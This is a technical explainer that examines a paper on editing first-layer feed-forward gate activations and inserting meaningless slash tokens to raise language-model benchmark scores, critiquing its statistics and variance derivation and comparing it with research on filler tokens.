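# Editing first-layer feed-forward activations to improve language-model reasoning without training

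## What the first feed-forward layer does and what it means to edit it

Activation redistribution changes how a language model answers, without retraining it, by altering some of the numbers inside its first feed-forward layer while it runs. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* as the Activation Redistribution Module (ARM) and tested it on seven openly available models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and five were instruction-tuned. The paper reports higher scores on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks and almost unchanged scores on tests of knowledge.

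The idea came from the observation that a long run of meaningless tokens in the prompt, such as slashes, can raise a model's accuracy. Gains from the edit could be real without being specific to reasoning. Even if they are real and specific to reasoning, their cause could differ from the one Shi and colleagues propose. Judging these points requires knowing what the edited numbers are and where they are in the model.

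### One token through the first layer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share the same structure but have their own weights, the numbers set by training. When someone sends a mathematics question containing the token "7" to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the seven models, the token arrives as an integer that gives its place in the vocabulary. The embedding, a look-up table, turns the integer into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which is the same wherever "7" occurs. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes how the vector keeps the same number of entries through the stack while their values change, until a final projection turns it into scores for the next token.

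Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer (often "MLP"), and neither overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result. The running total is the residual stream, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), with r(0) = the embedding,

where a(i) is the attention output of layer i and m(i) its feed-forward output. Every later layer reads this sum, so a change made in layer 1 reaches all the others.

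Attention is the only step where a token gets information from other tokens. For the token "7", the model computes a positive weight for each token up to and including "7", and the weights add up to one. It uses them to average vectors computed from those tokens, then multiplies the result by another matrix. Several attention heads do this in parallel. Afterwards, the vector for "7" contains some information about whether it followed a plus sign or a date.

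The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. Before it, and before attention too, comes RMSNorm, which brings the vector to a standard size:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √( (x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε )

Here d is the length of the vector, γ is a vector of learned weights, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Without γ, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become about (0.85, 1.13). *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) dropped the mean subtraction used in the older LayerNorm, on the hypothesis that removing the effect of scale was the useful part. Multiplying the whole residual stream by ten therefore doesn't change the feed-forward layer's input, but multiplying only the attention output by ten does, because it changes the stream's direction.

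The first layer does fairly basic work. Deleting it damages a model so badly that *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) treats it as an extension of the embedding more than as a normal layer. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split words that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer keeps whole ("table" into "ta" and "ble"). They then measured how closely the vector for the last piece, near the top of the stack, matched the vector for the intact word. In the second layer (their "Layer 1", since they count from zero), attention carries a weak signal from the first piece to the last, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the information already there. Setting that feed-forward output to zero lowered the match from 0.95 to 0.78, and doing the same in the first layer did comparable damage. From the fifth layer on, it had little effect.

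They also multiplied the second layer's feed-forward output by factors between 0 and 4. The match rose smoothly up to a factor of 1, the trained strength, and then declined, with no threshold. So early feed-forward layers help to assemble words out of pieces, and at least one of them responds gradually to editing. If an edit in the first layer improves reasoning, it presumably does so indirectly, by changing the vector that later layers process, since assembling words involves no arithmetic or logic.

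### The gate

All seven models use a gated feed-forward layer:

output = W_down( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

The input x is the normalised vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate matrix W_gate and the up-projection W_up each map its 4,096 numbers to 14,336. The layer applies the function SiLU to each entry of the gate's output, multiplies the result entry by entry with the up-projection's output, and uses the down-projection W_down to map the product back to 4,096 numbers for the residual stream. The three matrices hold about 176 million weights in this layer. Gemma models have the same structure but use GELU, a function with a very similar shape, instead of SiLU.

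Each of the 14,336 channels, indexed by j, has a gate activation g_j (the output of SiLU), an up-projection value u_j, and a fixed direction d_j, which is column j of W_down. The layer's output is the sum of g_j × u_j × d_j over all channels. A channel with g_j = 0 adds nothing, however large u_j is.

ARM edits the gate activations, g_j. In the code that Shi and colleagues print, the model computes these activations, the module alters a copy of them, and the altered copy multiplies the up-projection. If the edit shifts each g_j by δ_j, the layer's output shifts by the sum of δ_j × u_j × d_j. Adding 0.1 to g_j has almost no effect where u_j is 0.01, but subtracts half of d_j from the residual stream where u_j is −5. Raising a gate activation therefore doesn't necessarily strengthen the signal, because the effect also depends on u_j, which the edit doesn't change.

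Arora and colleagues call the product g_j × u_j "MLP activations", while Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, call it the intermediate vector. Findings about this product may not apply to the gate activations alone.

SiLU itself is simple:

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU gives 0 when the gate input z is 0 and comes close to z itself when z is large and positive (5.985 at z = 6). As z decreases below zero, the output falls to a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28, then rises back towards zero, reaching about −0.015 at z = −6. A gate input of −0.03 also gives about −0.015, so an edit made after SiLU treats a channel that the gate firmly suppresses the same as one whose gate input is close to zero.

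Small numbers of this kind are common. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Channels*, plotted gate values from several layers of LLaMA-2 and found that about 70% of the inputs to SiLU were negative. They conclude that about 70% of the outputs are close to zero. This is a loose definition of "close" because it includes every negative input, even −1.28, where SiLU's output is furthest below zero. ARM uses a narrower definition, with a threshold set from the spread of the activations.

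Channels with near-zero activations can still contribute to a model's output. Squared ReLU returns exactly zero for every negative input, and models that use it do have many inactive channels. *BitSparse* (2026) measured about 93% exact zeros in one such model, Nemotron-H-8B. SiLU and GELU rarely give an exact zero, so Szatkowski and colleagues measured what share of activations they could set to zero, smallest first and in all layers at once, before average accuracy over nine tasks fell by more than 1%. For gate activations, the share was 34% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it ranged from 33% (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) to 68% (Gemma3-27B) across the five instruction-tuned models that Shi and colleagues also use. The first layer's tolerance could be different, because these figures are for whole models and some early layers depart from the general pattern. Still, many of the small gate activations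 seem to contribute to the output, and an edit that changes them overwrites that contribution.

There is little theory to predict what such an edit will do. Shazeer (2020) introduced the gated design in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* and compared it with the older two-matrix layer at equal parameter count. Log-perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with the SiLU gate and 1.633 with the GELU gate. Shazeer gave no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen later adopted the SiLU version, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons for its success as poorly understood.

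### Activations, weights and prompts

A model's weights are stored in a file and are the same for every question. During a run, the model computes new activations for each token and then discards them. ARM changes activations, so switching it off restores the original model exactly.

Some activation edits are equivalent to weight edits. Multiplying every gate activation in a layer by the same number k (uniform rescaling) has the same effect as multiplying W_down by k, which could be saved as a new set of weights. No fixed change to the weights reproduces ARM, because which activations it changes depends on the token and the size of each change is random.

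Post-training is the usual way to improve a pretrained model. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token in a large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good responses, often followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. Both steps change the model's weights. Post-trained models usually have a suffix in their names, "Instruct" for Qwen and Llama and "it" for Gemma. Two of the seven models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, have no suffix because they are base models, trained heavily on mathematics. Qwen publishes separate Instruct versions of them.

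Prompting changes the input text and leaves the weights and the computation alone. Anyone with a chat window can do it, whereas editing activations requires control of the code that runs the model. Inserting meaningless tokens is a form of prompting, and ARM is an attempt to get the same benefit by editing activations.

Avoiding training is attractive partly because it saves computation. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* that a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights during training, takes about twice as long as a forward pass. Training also needs data and a learning signal, and continual updates may erase things the model knew. Editing internal representations avoids these problems, but Ji and colleagues list its need for manual prior knowledge as a limitation, since someone has to choose where to intervene and how strongly. ActAdd, a well-known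 earlier example, adds a fixed steering vector to the residual stream. This vector is the difference between the model's internal states on two contrasting prompts.

Editing activations is also scientifically interesting because it can reveal unused abilities. If a network with unchanged weights solves more problems after a small disturbance to its activations, then the ability to solve them was already in those weights, and the ordinary run did not use it.

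### Benchmarks and scoring

Shi and colleagues divide their benchmarks into "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" tasks. The counts below are for the test set, except those for BoolQ and HellaSwag, which are for the validation set that researchers normally use.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics problems | 500 | reasoning |
| AIME 2024, AIME 2025 | American high-school competition with whole-number answers | 30 each | reasoning |
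| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, four options | 198 | reasoning |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions that must pass unit tests | 164 | reasoning |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, sorted by date to limit overlap with training data | varies by release | reasoning |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems with several steps | 1,319 | non-reasoning |
| MMLU | Four-option questions in 57 subjects | about 14,000 | non-reasoning |
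| ARC (Easy, Challenge) | School science exam questions | 2,376 and 1,172 | non-reasoning |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 3,270 | non-reasoning |
| HellaSwag | Choice of the most plausible continuation | 10,042 | non-reasoning |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science, four options | 500 | non-reasoning |

GSM8K is in a strange place. Its problems call for several steps of arithmetic, and most researchers use it as a test of reasoning.

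The main score for the reasoning tasks is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Shi and colleagues also report pass@3 on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, the share solved in at least one of three attempts. A problem that a model solves with probability p counts as p toward the pass@1 average and 1 − (1 − p)³ toward the pass@3 average. More varied answers can therefore raise pass@3 without changing pass@1. For example, a model that always solves one of two problems and never the other scores 50% on both measures, while a model with an even chance on each problem scores 50% on pass@1 and 87.5% on pass@3.

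The smallest possible change in a benchmark score depends on the number of questions. In one pass through the test, one more correct answer adds 0.2 points on MATH-500, about 0.5 on GPQA Diamond and 3.3 on either AIME.

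## Meaningless tokens in the prompt and their effect on accuracy

The meaningless tokens that inspired activation redistribution were mostly slashes. Shi and colleagues put them between the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the input) and the question, and the model then wrote a full solution as usual.

The effect of inserting n slashes between the system prompt and the question is the accuracy with the slashes minus the accuracy without them, for the same model and benchmark. It can be positive for some values of n and negative for others.

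A token can attend only to tokens before it, so slashes placed before the question have the same internal vectors for every problem in the benchmark. They can change the model's general behavior, much as a different system prompt would, but the model can't process any part of a particular problem at those positions.

### The slash experiment

Shi and colleagues tested six models on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, averaging results over five runs. Four of the models also appear in the ARM experiments, and the other two come from DeepSeek.

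| Model | MATH-500, without → with slashes (gain) | AIME 2024, without → with slashes (gain) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.9 → 65.9 (+2.0) | 14.4 → 17.5 (+3.1) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.3 → 74.6 (+2.3) | 23.1 → 23.3 (+0.2) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.7 → 53.1 (+0.4) | 3.2 → 4.4 (+1.2) |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 39.5 → 42.1 (+2.6) | 7.8 → 12.3 (+4.5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.8 → 42.1 (+0.3) | 7.9 → 9.9 (+2.0) |
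| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.3 → 81.7 (+0.4) | 17.6 → 22.8 (+5.2) |

All twelve scores rose, by an average of 1.3 points on MATH-500 and 2.7 points on AIME 2024 (less than one problem out of 30). If slashes had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all twelve would rise about once in 4,096 tries. This consistency is the best evidence for a general effect. But the calculation assumes that the researchers fixed the number of slashes before they saw any scores, and the paper says only that they used "appropriate lengths".

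Most of the individual gains are too small to interpret. Three of the MATH-500 gains are 0.3 or 0.4 points, about two more correct answers out of 500, and the paper doesn't report the spread across the five runs. The AIME averages are also hard to reconcile with the stated procedure. Five runs over 30 questions produce 150 answers, so every average should be a multiple of two-thirds of a point, but only one of the twelve AIME scores (23.3) is. Perhaps the researchers averaged over more samples than they describe.

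One of the paper's worked examples asks for the greatest integer less than (√7 + √5)⁶. Without slashes, the model writes a Python program, makes up its output and answers 10,396. With slashes, it expands the expression by hand and gets the correct answer, 13,535. On a word problem about dog walkers, the model again writes code and gets the wrong answer without slashes, but uses algebra and gets the right answer when they are added. In a third example, the model with slashes finds the correct phase shift of a sine curve, π, but first wrongly states that the curve starts at its minimum.

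These cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens. They do suggest that part of the gain may come from slashes sometimes keeping a model from writing code it can't run. That would improve accuracy, but not obviously reasoning. Counting how many answers contain code with and without slashes in the prompt would be an easy check.

### Changing the position, length and symbol

The effect of meaningless tokens depends heavily on their position. Shi and colleagues tried slashes in four places in the prompt, on a model whose baseline matches Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Slashes between the system prompt and the question raised MATH-500 accuracy from 72.4 to 75.0. Accuracy fell to 69.6 with slashes at the beginning of the system prompt and to 51.2 with slashes at a random place in the input. It fell to zero with slashes at the end, because the model kept producing slashes.

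The loss at a random place is easy to understand, since a run of slashes in the middle of a sentence or formula makes it harder to read. The loss at the beginning is harder to reconcile with a general effect of meaningless tokens, because the slashes are still in one block ahead of the question. Shi and colleagues guess that they disrupt the system prompt, which now comes after them. The same test shows a much smaller effect on AIME 2024, where the score is 23.3 with the slashes in the best position, against a baseline of 23.1, and 21.1 with them either at the beginning or at a random place.

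To test the effect of length, Shi and colleagues inserted between 0 and 70 tokens and measured the accuracy of five models on MATH-500. Short runs of tokens mostly beat the baseline, but accuracy jumped up and down as the length changed. Beyond a certain length it fell sharply, which they attribute to the slashes' growing influence on attention. This fall looks like a real effect of length, but the earlier jumps look more like noise or sensitivity to arbitrary details of the prompt.

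They also compared slashes with question marks, trying several lengths of each and keeping the best-performing configuration.

| Model | MATH-500 baseline | Change with slashes | Change with question marks | AIME 2024 baseline | Change with slashes | Change with question marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.6 | +3.2 | −5.4 | 14.4 | +4.4 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.4 | +2.6 | −2.8 | 23.3 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
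| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.0 | +3.0 | +1.6 | 3.3 | 0 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 39.6 | +1.8 | +3.8 | 7.8 | +4.4 | +4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.4 | +1.2 | −1.2 | 11.1 | −3.3 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 80.8 | +0.2 | +0.8 | 18.9 | +1.1 | +2.2 |

On MATH-500, question marks helped three models and hurt three. The largest loss, 5.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, exceeds any gain from slashes on that benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 3.3 points on AIME with slashes but gained 2.0 in the main experiment. Its MATH-500 baseline differs by 6.4 points between the two experiments, twice the largest gain from slashes. The paper finds no single pattern and does not explain why different symbols have different effects.

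Keeping the best length also inflates the gains. If slashes have no effect and each measured score has a random error with standard deviation s, the best of five scores will be about 1.16s above the true value on average. Every MATH-500 score in this comparison is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with a single pass through 500 questions. If so, s is at most 2.1 points for a model that solves 64% of the problems, and smaller if the model solves some problems nearly always and others almost never. Picking the best of five lengths could therefore produce an average apparent gain of up to about 2.5 points even if slashes did nothing. The average gain from slashes here is 2.0 points. Question marks lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 score even at the selected length, so if the researchers picked the best length for each benchmark separately, question marks hurt at every length they tried.

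The tokens don't have to be meaningless. Shi and colleagues inserted the word "he" 55 times in the same place and found that this helped too. They report that a random sentence harms performance, but they support this with attention plots and give no accuracy figures. They suggest that the benefit comes from repetition, because identical tokens all push the model's internal vectors in roughly the same direction, while a sentence adds varied content that the model has to process.

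The result with "he" and the twelve gains with slashes are consistent with repeated tokens in this position helping in general, but the result with question marks is not, since they are just as repetitive and meaningless. A useful control would be to make ordinary changes to the prompt, for example by rewording the system prompt in ten harmless ways and keeping the best version for each model. If that also produced gains of two points, the effect of slashes would be another case of models being sensitive to their prompts. Shi and colleagues do not report such a test, but they concede that the effect "may be unstable or difficult to generalize across tasks" and offer this as a reason to prefer ARM.

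### Filler tokens after the question

This effect is easy to confuse with that of filler tokens, which is better studied. Filler tokens are uninformative tokens between the question and the answer, usually in tests where the model has to answer immediately without writing out any reasoning. Because they come after the question, they can attend to it. The model computes a full set of internal vectors at each filler position, and the answer can attend to those vectors. The model can therefore use filler tokens as working space, which it can't do with slashes that come before the question.

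Early results were mostly negative. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a small study at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that transformers can use rows of dots to solve two hard algorithmic tasks that they otherwise fail, but that this is difficult to learn. Later work has made such training more practical. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, trained models to replace written reasoning with short strings from a reserved vocabulary, and report comparable performance with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens.

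More recent models can benefit from filler without any special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, asked models for an immediate answer to 907 fairly easy competition problems. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Adding dots, adding placeholder Latin text, and repeating the problem worked about as well. On generated arithmetic problems, adding numbers raised accuracy more, from 46.8% to 58.7%.

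Of the 17 models that Greenblatt tested with filler on arithmetic, only five improved significantly. Eleven showed no significant change, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53.2% to 31.8%. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) also reports no improvement from padding questions with periods, in a test of seven models from early 2025, so a longer input isn't enough by itself. The padding was a control for the main experiment, in which repeating the whole prompt gave a significant improvement in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark.

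In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) give the most detailed account of what happens at the filler positions. They tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of question that require an intermediate result. The prompt contained five solved examples that also included filler, and the models had to answer without written reasoning.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
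|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Letter of a retrieved name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | A value that depends on a chain of invented variables | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 (easier version) |

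These gains are much larger than most gains from slashes, and Brauer and colleagues could trace them inside the model. In one layer of DeepSeek V3, the answer position gave 15.8% of its attention to the question without filler. With filler, it gave only 3–4% to the question and 13–18% to the filler, which was itself attending to the question. The researchers also converted the internal vectors at the filler positions into the tokens those vectors most resembled, and found the intermediate results. For a sum of two atomic numbers, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer.

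One experiment tested whether the model uses the information stored at the filler positions. It used pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, and copied the stored vectors at the filler positions from the first question's run into the second's, changing nothing else. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens in the second run, and in 13% of the pairs the model gave that answer. So the vectors at the dots contained information about the particular question, and the model's answer depended on it.

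### Filler before the question

No other group seems to have published a replication of the slash experiment. The closest evidence comes from studies that moved filler ahead of the question. Brauer and colleagues found no improvement on their tasks when they did this. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 with the repeated word "pause" as filler. Putting the filler after the question raised accuracy by 8.9 points on four-digit multiplication and 6.7 points on multi-step arithmetic. Putting it before the question changed accuracy by +1.6 and −1.6 points, which is close to zero given the margins of error.

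This is expected if filler tokens work by processing the question, but it doesn't refute the slash effect. In all these tests the model had to answer immediately, while Shi and colleagues let theirs write a full solution, often hundreds of tokens long. A small change at the start of a solution can change the rest of it, as in the examples where the model switched from code to algebra. A test that allows only a number as the answer can't detect this. These tests also used far larger models than Shi and colleagues did, and their prompts contained solved examples.

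If slashes before a question made a model generally better at arithmetic or at recalling facts within a single step, these tests should have shown some improvement, but their results were null. If the slash effect is real, it probably depends largely on the written solution.

The format of the prompt also explains why tokens after the question help in the filler studies, while slashes in that position brought accuracy down to zero. The filler studies follow the extra tokens with a cue such as "Answer:", which prompts the model to stop and respond. Without a cue, a prompt that ends in slashes encourages the model to write more slashes. Extra tokens can reduce accuracy even with a cue. Baherwani and colleagues found that a list of animal names after the question cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to zero, because the model dropped the short answer format and wrote very long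 outputs.

One experiment by Baherwani and colleagues is consistent with a more direct effect. They gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems with no solved examples, and adding counting tokens after the question raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when they blocked the counting tokens from attending to anything before them, which left the filler with no access to the question, just like slashes placed in front of it. At least in this setting, tokens that carry no information about the problem can help a model that writes no reasoning. The benefit isn't robust, since the same kind of filler lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 67.9% when the prompt included ten solved examples. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens may redistribute attention or shift the positions of other tokens. Shi and colleagues also begin their explanation of the slash effect with redistributed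 attention.

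## From diluted attention to fewer near-zero activations

Shi and colleagues trace the effect of the slashes to the first layer. Their explanation has four steps:

1. The slashes take a share of each later token's attention. This shrinks the token's attention output by a factor λ and adds a nearly constant vector to it.
2. Both changes raise the variance of the gate's input.
3. A more variable input raises the mean and variance of the gate's output, so fewer activations are close to zero.
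4. Measurements in three models show this shift.

The attention step is close to exact in the first layer. The variance derivation doesn't establish its conclusion, but the measurements stand without it.

### Diluted attention

An attention head gets its weights by scoring each visible token, exponentiating the scores and dividing each by their sum (the softmax). It uses the weights to average the tokens' value vectors. Adding slashes adds terms to the sum, so all the old weights shrink by the same factor:

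λ = Z_old / (Z_old + Z_slash)

new output = λ × old output + (1 − λ) × average value vector of the slashes

Here Z_old and Z_slash are the sums of the exponentiated scores for the original tokens and the slashes. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) derives the same identity for prefix tuning, a training method that puts learned vectors in front of the input. For Shi and colleagues' formula to work, λ must be the share of attention that remains, which is 0.95 after a 5% drop, although they call it the "drop percentage".

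Suppose that the last token of a question can see 100 original tokens, and that 50 slashes take 5% of its attention. The average weight of an original token falls from 1% to 0.95%, and each slash gets 0.1%. If the head's output was (2, −1) and the slashes' value vector is (0.4, 0.8), the new output is

0.95 × (2, −1) + 0.05 × (0.4, 0.8) = (1.92, −0.91).

A loss of only 5% means that a slash's exponentiated score is about a tenth of the average for the other tokens. If the scores were equal, the slashes would take a third of the attention. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) similarly bounds the loss from adding old video frames to a model's input. That loss depends on the number of frames and how closely they match what the model is attending to. The loss from the slashes also shrinks as the model writes. Once 500 original and generated tokens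 are visible, the same slashes take about 1% of the attention if average scores stay the same. Tokens in the system prompt lose nothing because they come before the slashes.

The added vector is more regular than the argument needs. If the tokenizer cuts the run of slashes into identical pieces, they all enter the first layer with the same embedding. These models encode position in the attention scores but not in the value vectors, so every slash has the same value vector, v, within one head. The added vector therefore depends only on the total attention a token gives the slashes, not on how it divides that attention among them.

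Shi and colleagues checked for dilution by measuring the average attention each prompt token receives from all later tokens in first-layer heads of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma3-4B. The original tokens received less attention when the prompt contained slashes, mainly because the highest peaks were lower.

These averages hide differences in λ, which depends on the token and the head, so strictly each token has a separate transformation in each head. A single λ could still be a fair approximation if the softmax sums were stable. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) offers some support for this. In six heads whose attention fades slowly with distance, the sum was moderately stable over the course of a text, after correction for position. But that test always used the word "the" as the current token, so it doesn't show that a digit and a plus sign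 would have similar sums.

The slashes also push the question further from the system prompt. Attention scores in these models depend on the distance between tokens, so this shift can change the question's attention to the system prompt, an effect that λ does not include. The shift does not affect attention within the question, because the distances between its tokens stay the same.

Apart from such position effects, dilution can't change which of the original tokens get the most attention from a first-layer head. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) makes this point about prompts and learned prefixes in general. It concludes that added context can bring out or combine skills a model already has, but can't teach it a task that needs new attention patterns.

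The restriction is much weaker for a whole model, because later layers compute their scores from vectors that the first layer has already altered. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, found that learned prefixes change attention patterns considerably in deep language models, and that longer prefixes change them more. A small change in the first layer could therefore have large effects later, though not necessarily good ones. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies the same kind of dilution as the cause of failures to find documents in very long inputs, and tries to counteract the dilution by making the softmax sharper.

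### The variance of the gate's input

Shi and colleagues write the residual stream after attention as

x(λ) = r + λUA,

where r is the stream before attention (in the first layer, the embedding), A is the attention output and U is the projection matrix that multiplies it. After RMSNorm, the gate matrix turns x into the gate inputs, with z_j for channel j. Let s_j be the rate at which z_j changes as λ changes. For a small change Δλ, the variance of z_j across tokens becomes approximately

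Var(z_j) + 2 Cov(z_j, s_j) Δλ + Var(s_j) (Δλ)².

The last term is always positive, but the middle term can be negative. Even in the worst case, the last term outweighs it when

|Δλ| > 2 |Cov(z_j, s_j)| / Var(s_j).

The paper argues that the last term dominates as Δλ grows, "guaranteeing a strictly increasing overall variance". But the size of Δλ is limited, because λ is 1 without slashes and adding them can only lower it towards 0. With a 5% loss of attention, Δλ is −0.05, so the condition requires Var(s_j) to be more than 40 times |Cov(z_j, s_j)|.

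For example, let Var(z_j) = 1, Var(s_j) = 0.5 and Cov(z_j, s_j) = 0.1. The slashes meet the condition only if they take more than 40% of the attention. If they take 5%, the middle term subtracts 0.01 and the last term adds 0.00125, so the variance falls from 1 to 0.991.

The approximation fails for large changes, so the paper's appendix also gives an upper limit for |Δλ|, derived by subtracting a cubic term to allow for the error. With that term included, the lower limit above no longer guarantees an increase. Doubling the lower limit to 4 |Cov(z_j, s_j)| / Var(s_j) restores the guarantee but makes the condition even harder to meet.

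The condition is needed only when the covariance is positive. If the covariance is negative, any fall in λ raises the variance, because the middle term is then a product of two negative numbers. With a covariance of −0.1 in the example, the variance rises to 1.011.

The covariance could well be negative. Attention outputs are averages over many tokens, so they may vary less from token to token than the embeddings do. Reducing their share of the sum would then make the normalised vectors more varied. So the conclusion could be right, but it would depend on the sign of the covariance rather than on the squared term in the proof. Anyone with access to the model could measure the covariance in a single run, but the paper does not report it.

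Shi and colleagues also describe the added vector inconsistently. When they describe attention, they say that the slashes push all outputs in roughly one direction, but when they derive the variance, they model the same push as random noise with mean zero, drawn independently of the attention output. Adding the same number to every token's gate input leaves its variance unchanged, whereas adding independent noise with variance 0.01 raises it by 0.01. The increase in variance therefore comes from the assumption of noise.

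The push is also tied to the shrinkage, because λ sets the size of both. The identity from the attention step can be rearranged as

new output = old output + (1 − λ)(v − old output).

The slashes move each output a fraction 1 − λ of the way towards the same vector v. If λ is 0.95 for every token, the differences between tokens shrink by 5% and the variance of the head's output falls by almost 10%. Any increase in variance at the gate would have to come later, when the model adds the embedding and normalises the sum, or from differences in λ between tokens.

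A constant push could widen the histograms without making any single channel more variable, because the histograms pool all the channels. The same vector raises the gate input in some channels and lowers it in others. Suppose two channels each take the values −0.1 and 0.1. Shifting one channel up by 0.2 and the other down by 0.2 leaves the variance within each channel at 0.01 but raises the pooled variance from 0.01 to 0.05. However, a constant push would give nearly the same offset to every token, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the change strengthens informative signals.

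### What RMSNorm can absorb

Shi and colleagues also say RMSNorm "largely absorbs this change". They use this to explain why slashes are harmless and random sentences are not. But if RMSNorm removed most of the change, little of it would be left to raise the variance of the gate's input.

RMSNorm removes only changes in a vector's length. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, a later paper from the same group (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), notes that RMSNorm without its learned weights preserves direction exactly. Adding (0.3, 0.4) to the vector (3, 4) only makes it longer, so the normalised result is still about (0.85, 1.13). Adding (−0.4, 0.3), which has the same length as (0.3, 0.4) but is perpendicular to (3, 4), changes the result to about (0.73, 1.21).

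In a space of 4,096 dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, and on average only 1/4,096 of a random vector's squared length lies along a given direction. RMSNorm should therefore remove very little of the push from the slashes, unless that push points along the residual stream. This supports the variance argument but undermines the explanation of why slashes do no harm. The paper's appendix likewise assumes that part of the push survives normalisation.

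A better explanation would be that the slashes get little attention, so the push is small to begin with. A small push could still change a histogram of thousands of activations per token.

### From the gate's input to its output

Assume now that the variance of the gate's input does rise. To work out what happens to the output, Shi and colleagues use a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there:

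φ(μ + δ) ≈ φ(μ) + φ′(μ) δ + ½ φ″(μ) δ²

Here φ is SiLU or GELU, μ is the starting value and δ is the disturbance. At zero, SiLU's value is 0 and its first and second derivatives are both 0.5. If δ has mean zero and variance V, the slope term averages out and

mean of the output ≈ ½ × 0.5 × V = V/4

variance of the output ≈ 0.5² × V = V/4.

The mean rises because SiLU curves upward at zero, so a step up raises the output by more than an equal step down lowers it. For instance, SiLU(0.2) is 0.110 and SiLU(−0.2) is −0.090, which average to 0.010. GELU has the same slope at zero but a larger second derivative, about 0.8, so its mean is higher, about 0.4V.

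The effect on near-zero activations is modest. For example, a channel whose inputs are centred on zero with a variance of 0.04 has outputs with a mean of about 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, about 38% of them lie within 0.05 of zero. Raising the input variance by 10% lowers that share to about 36.5%.

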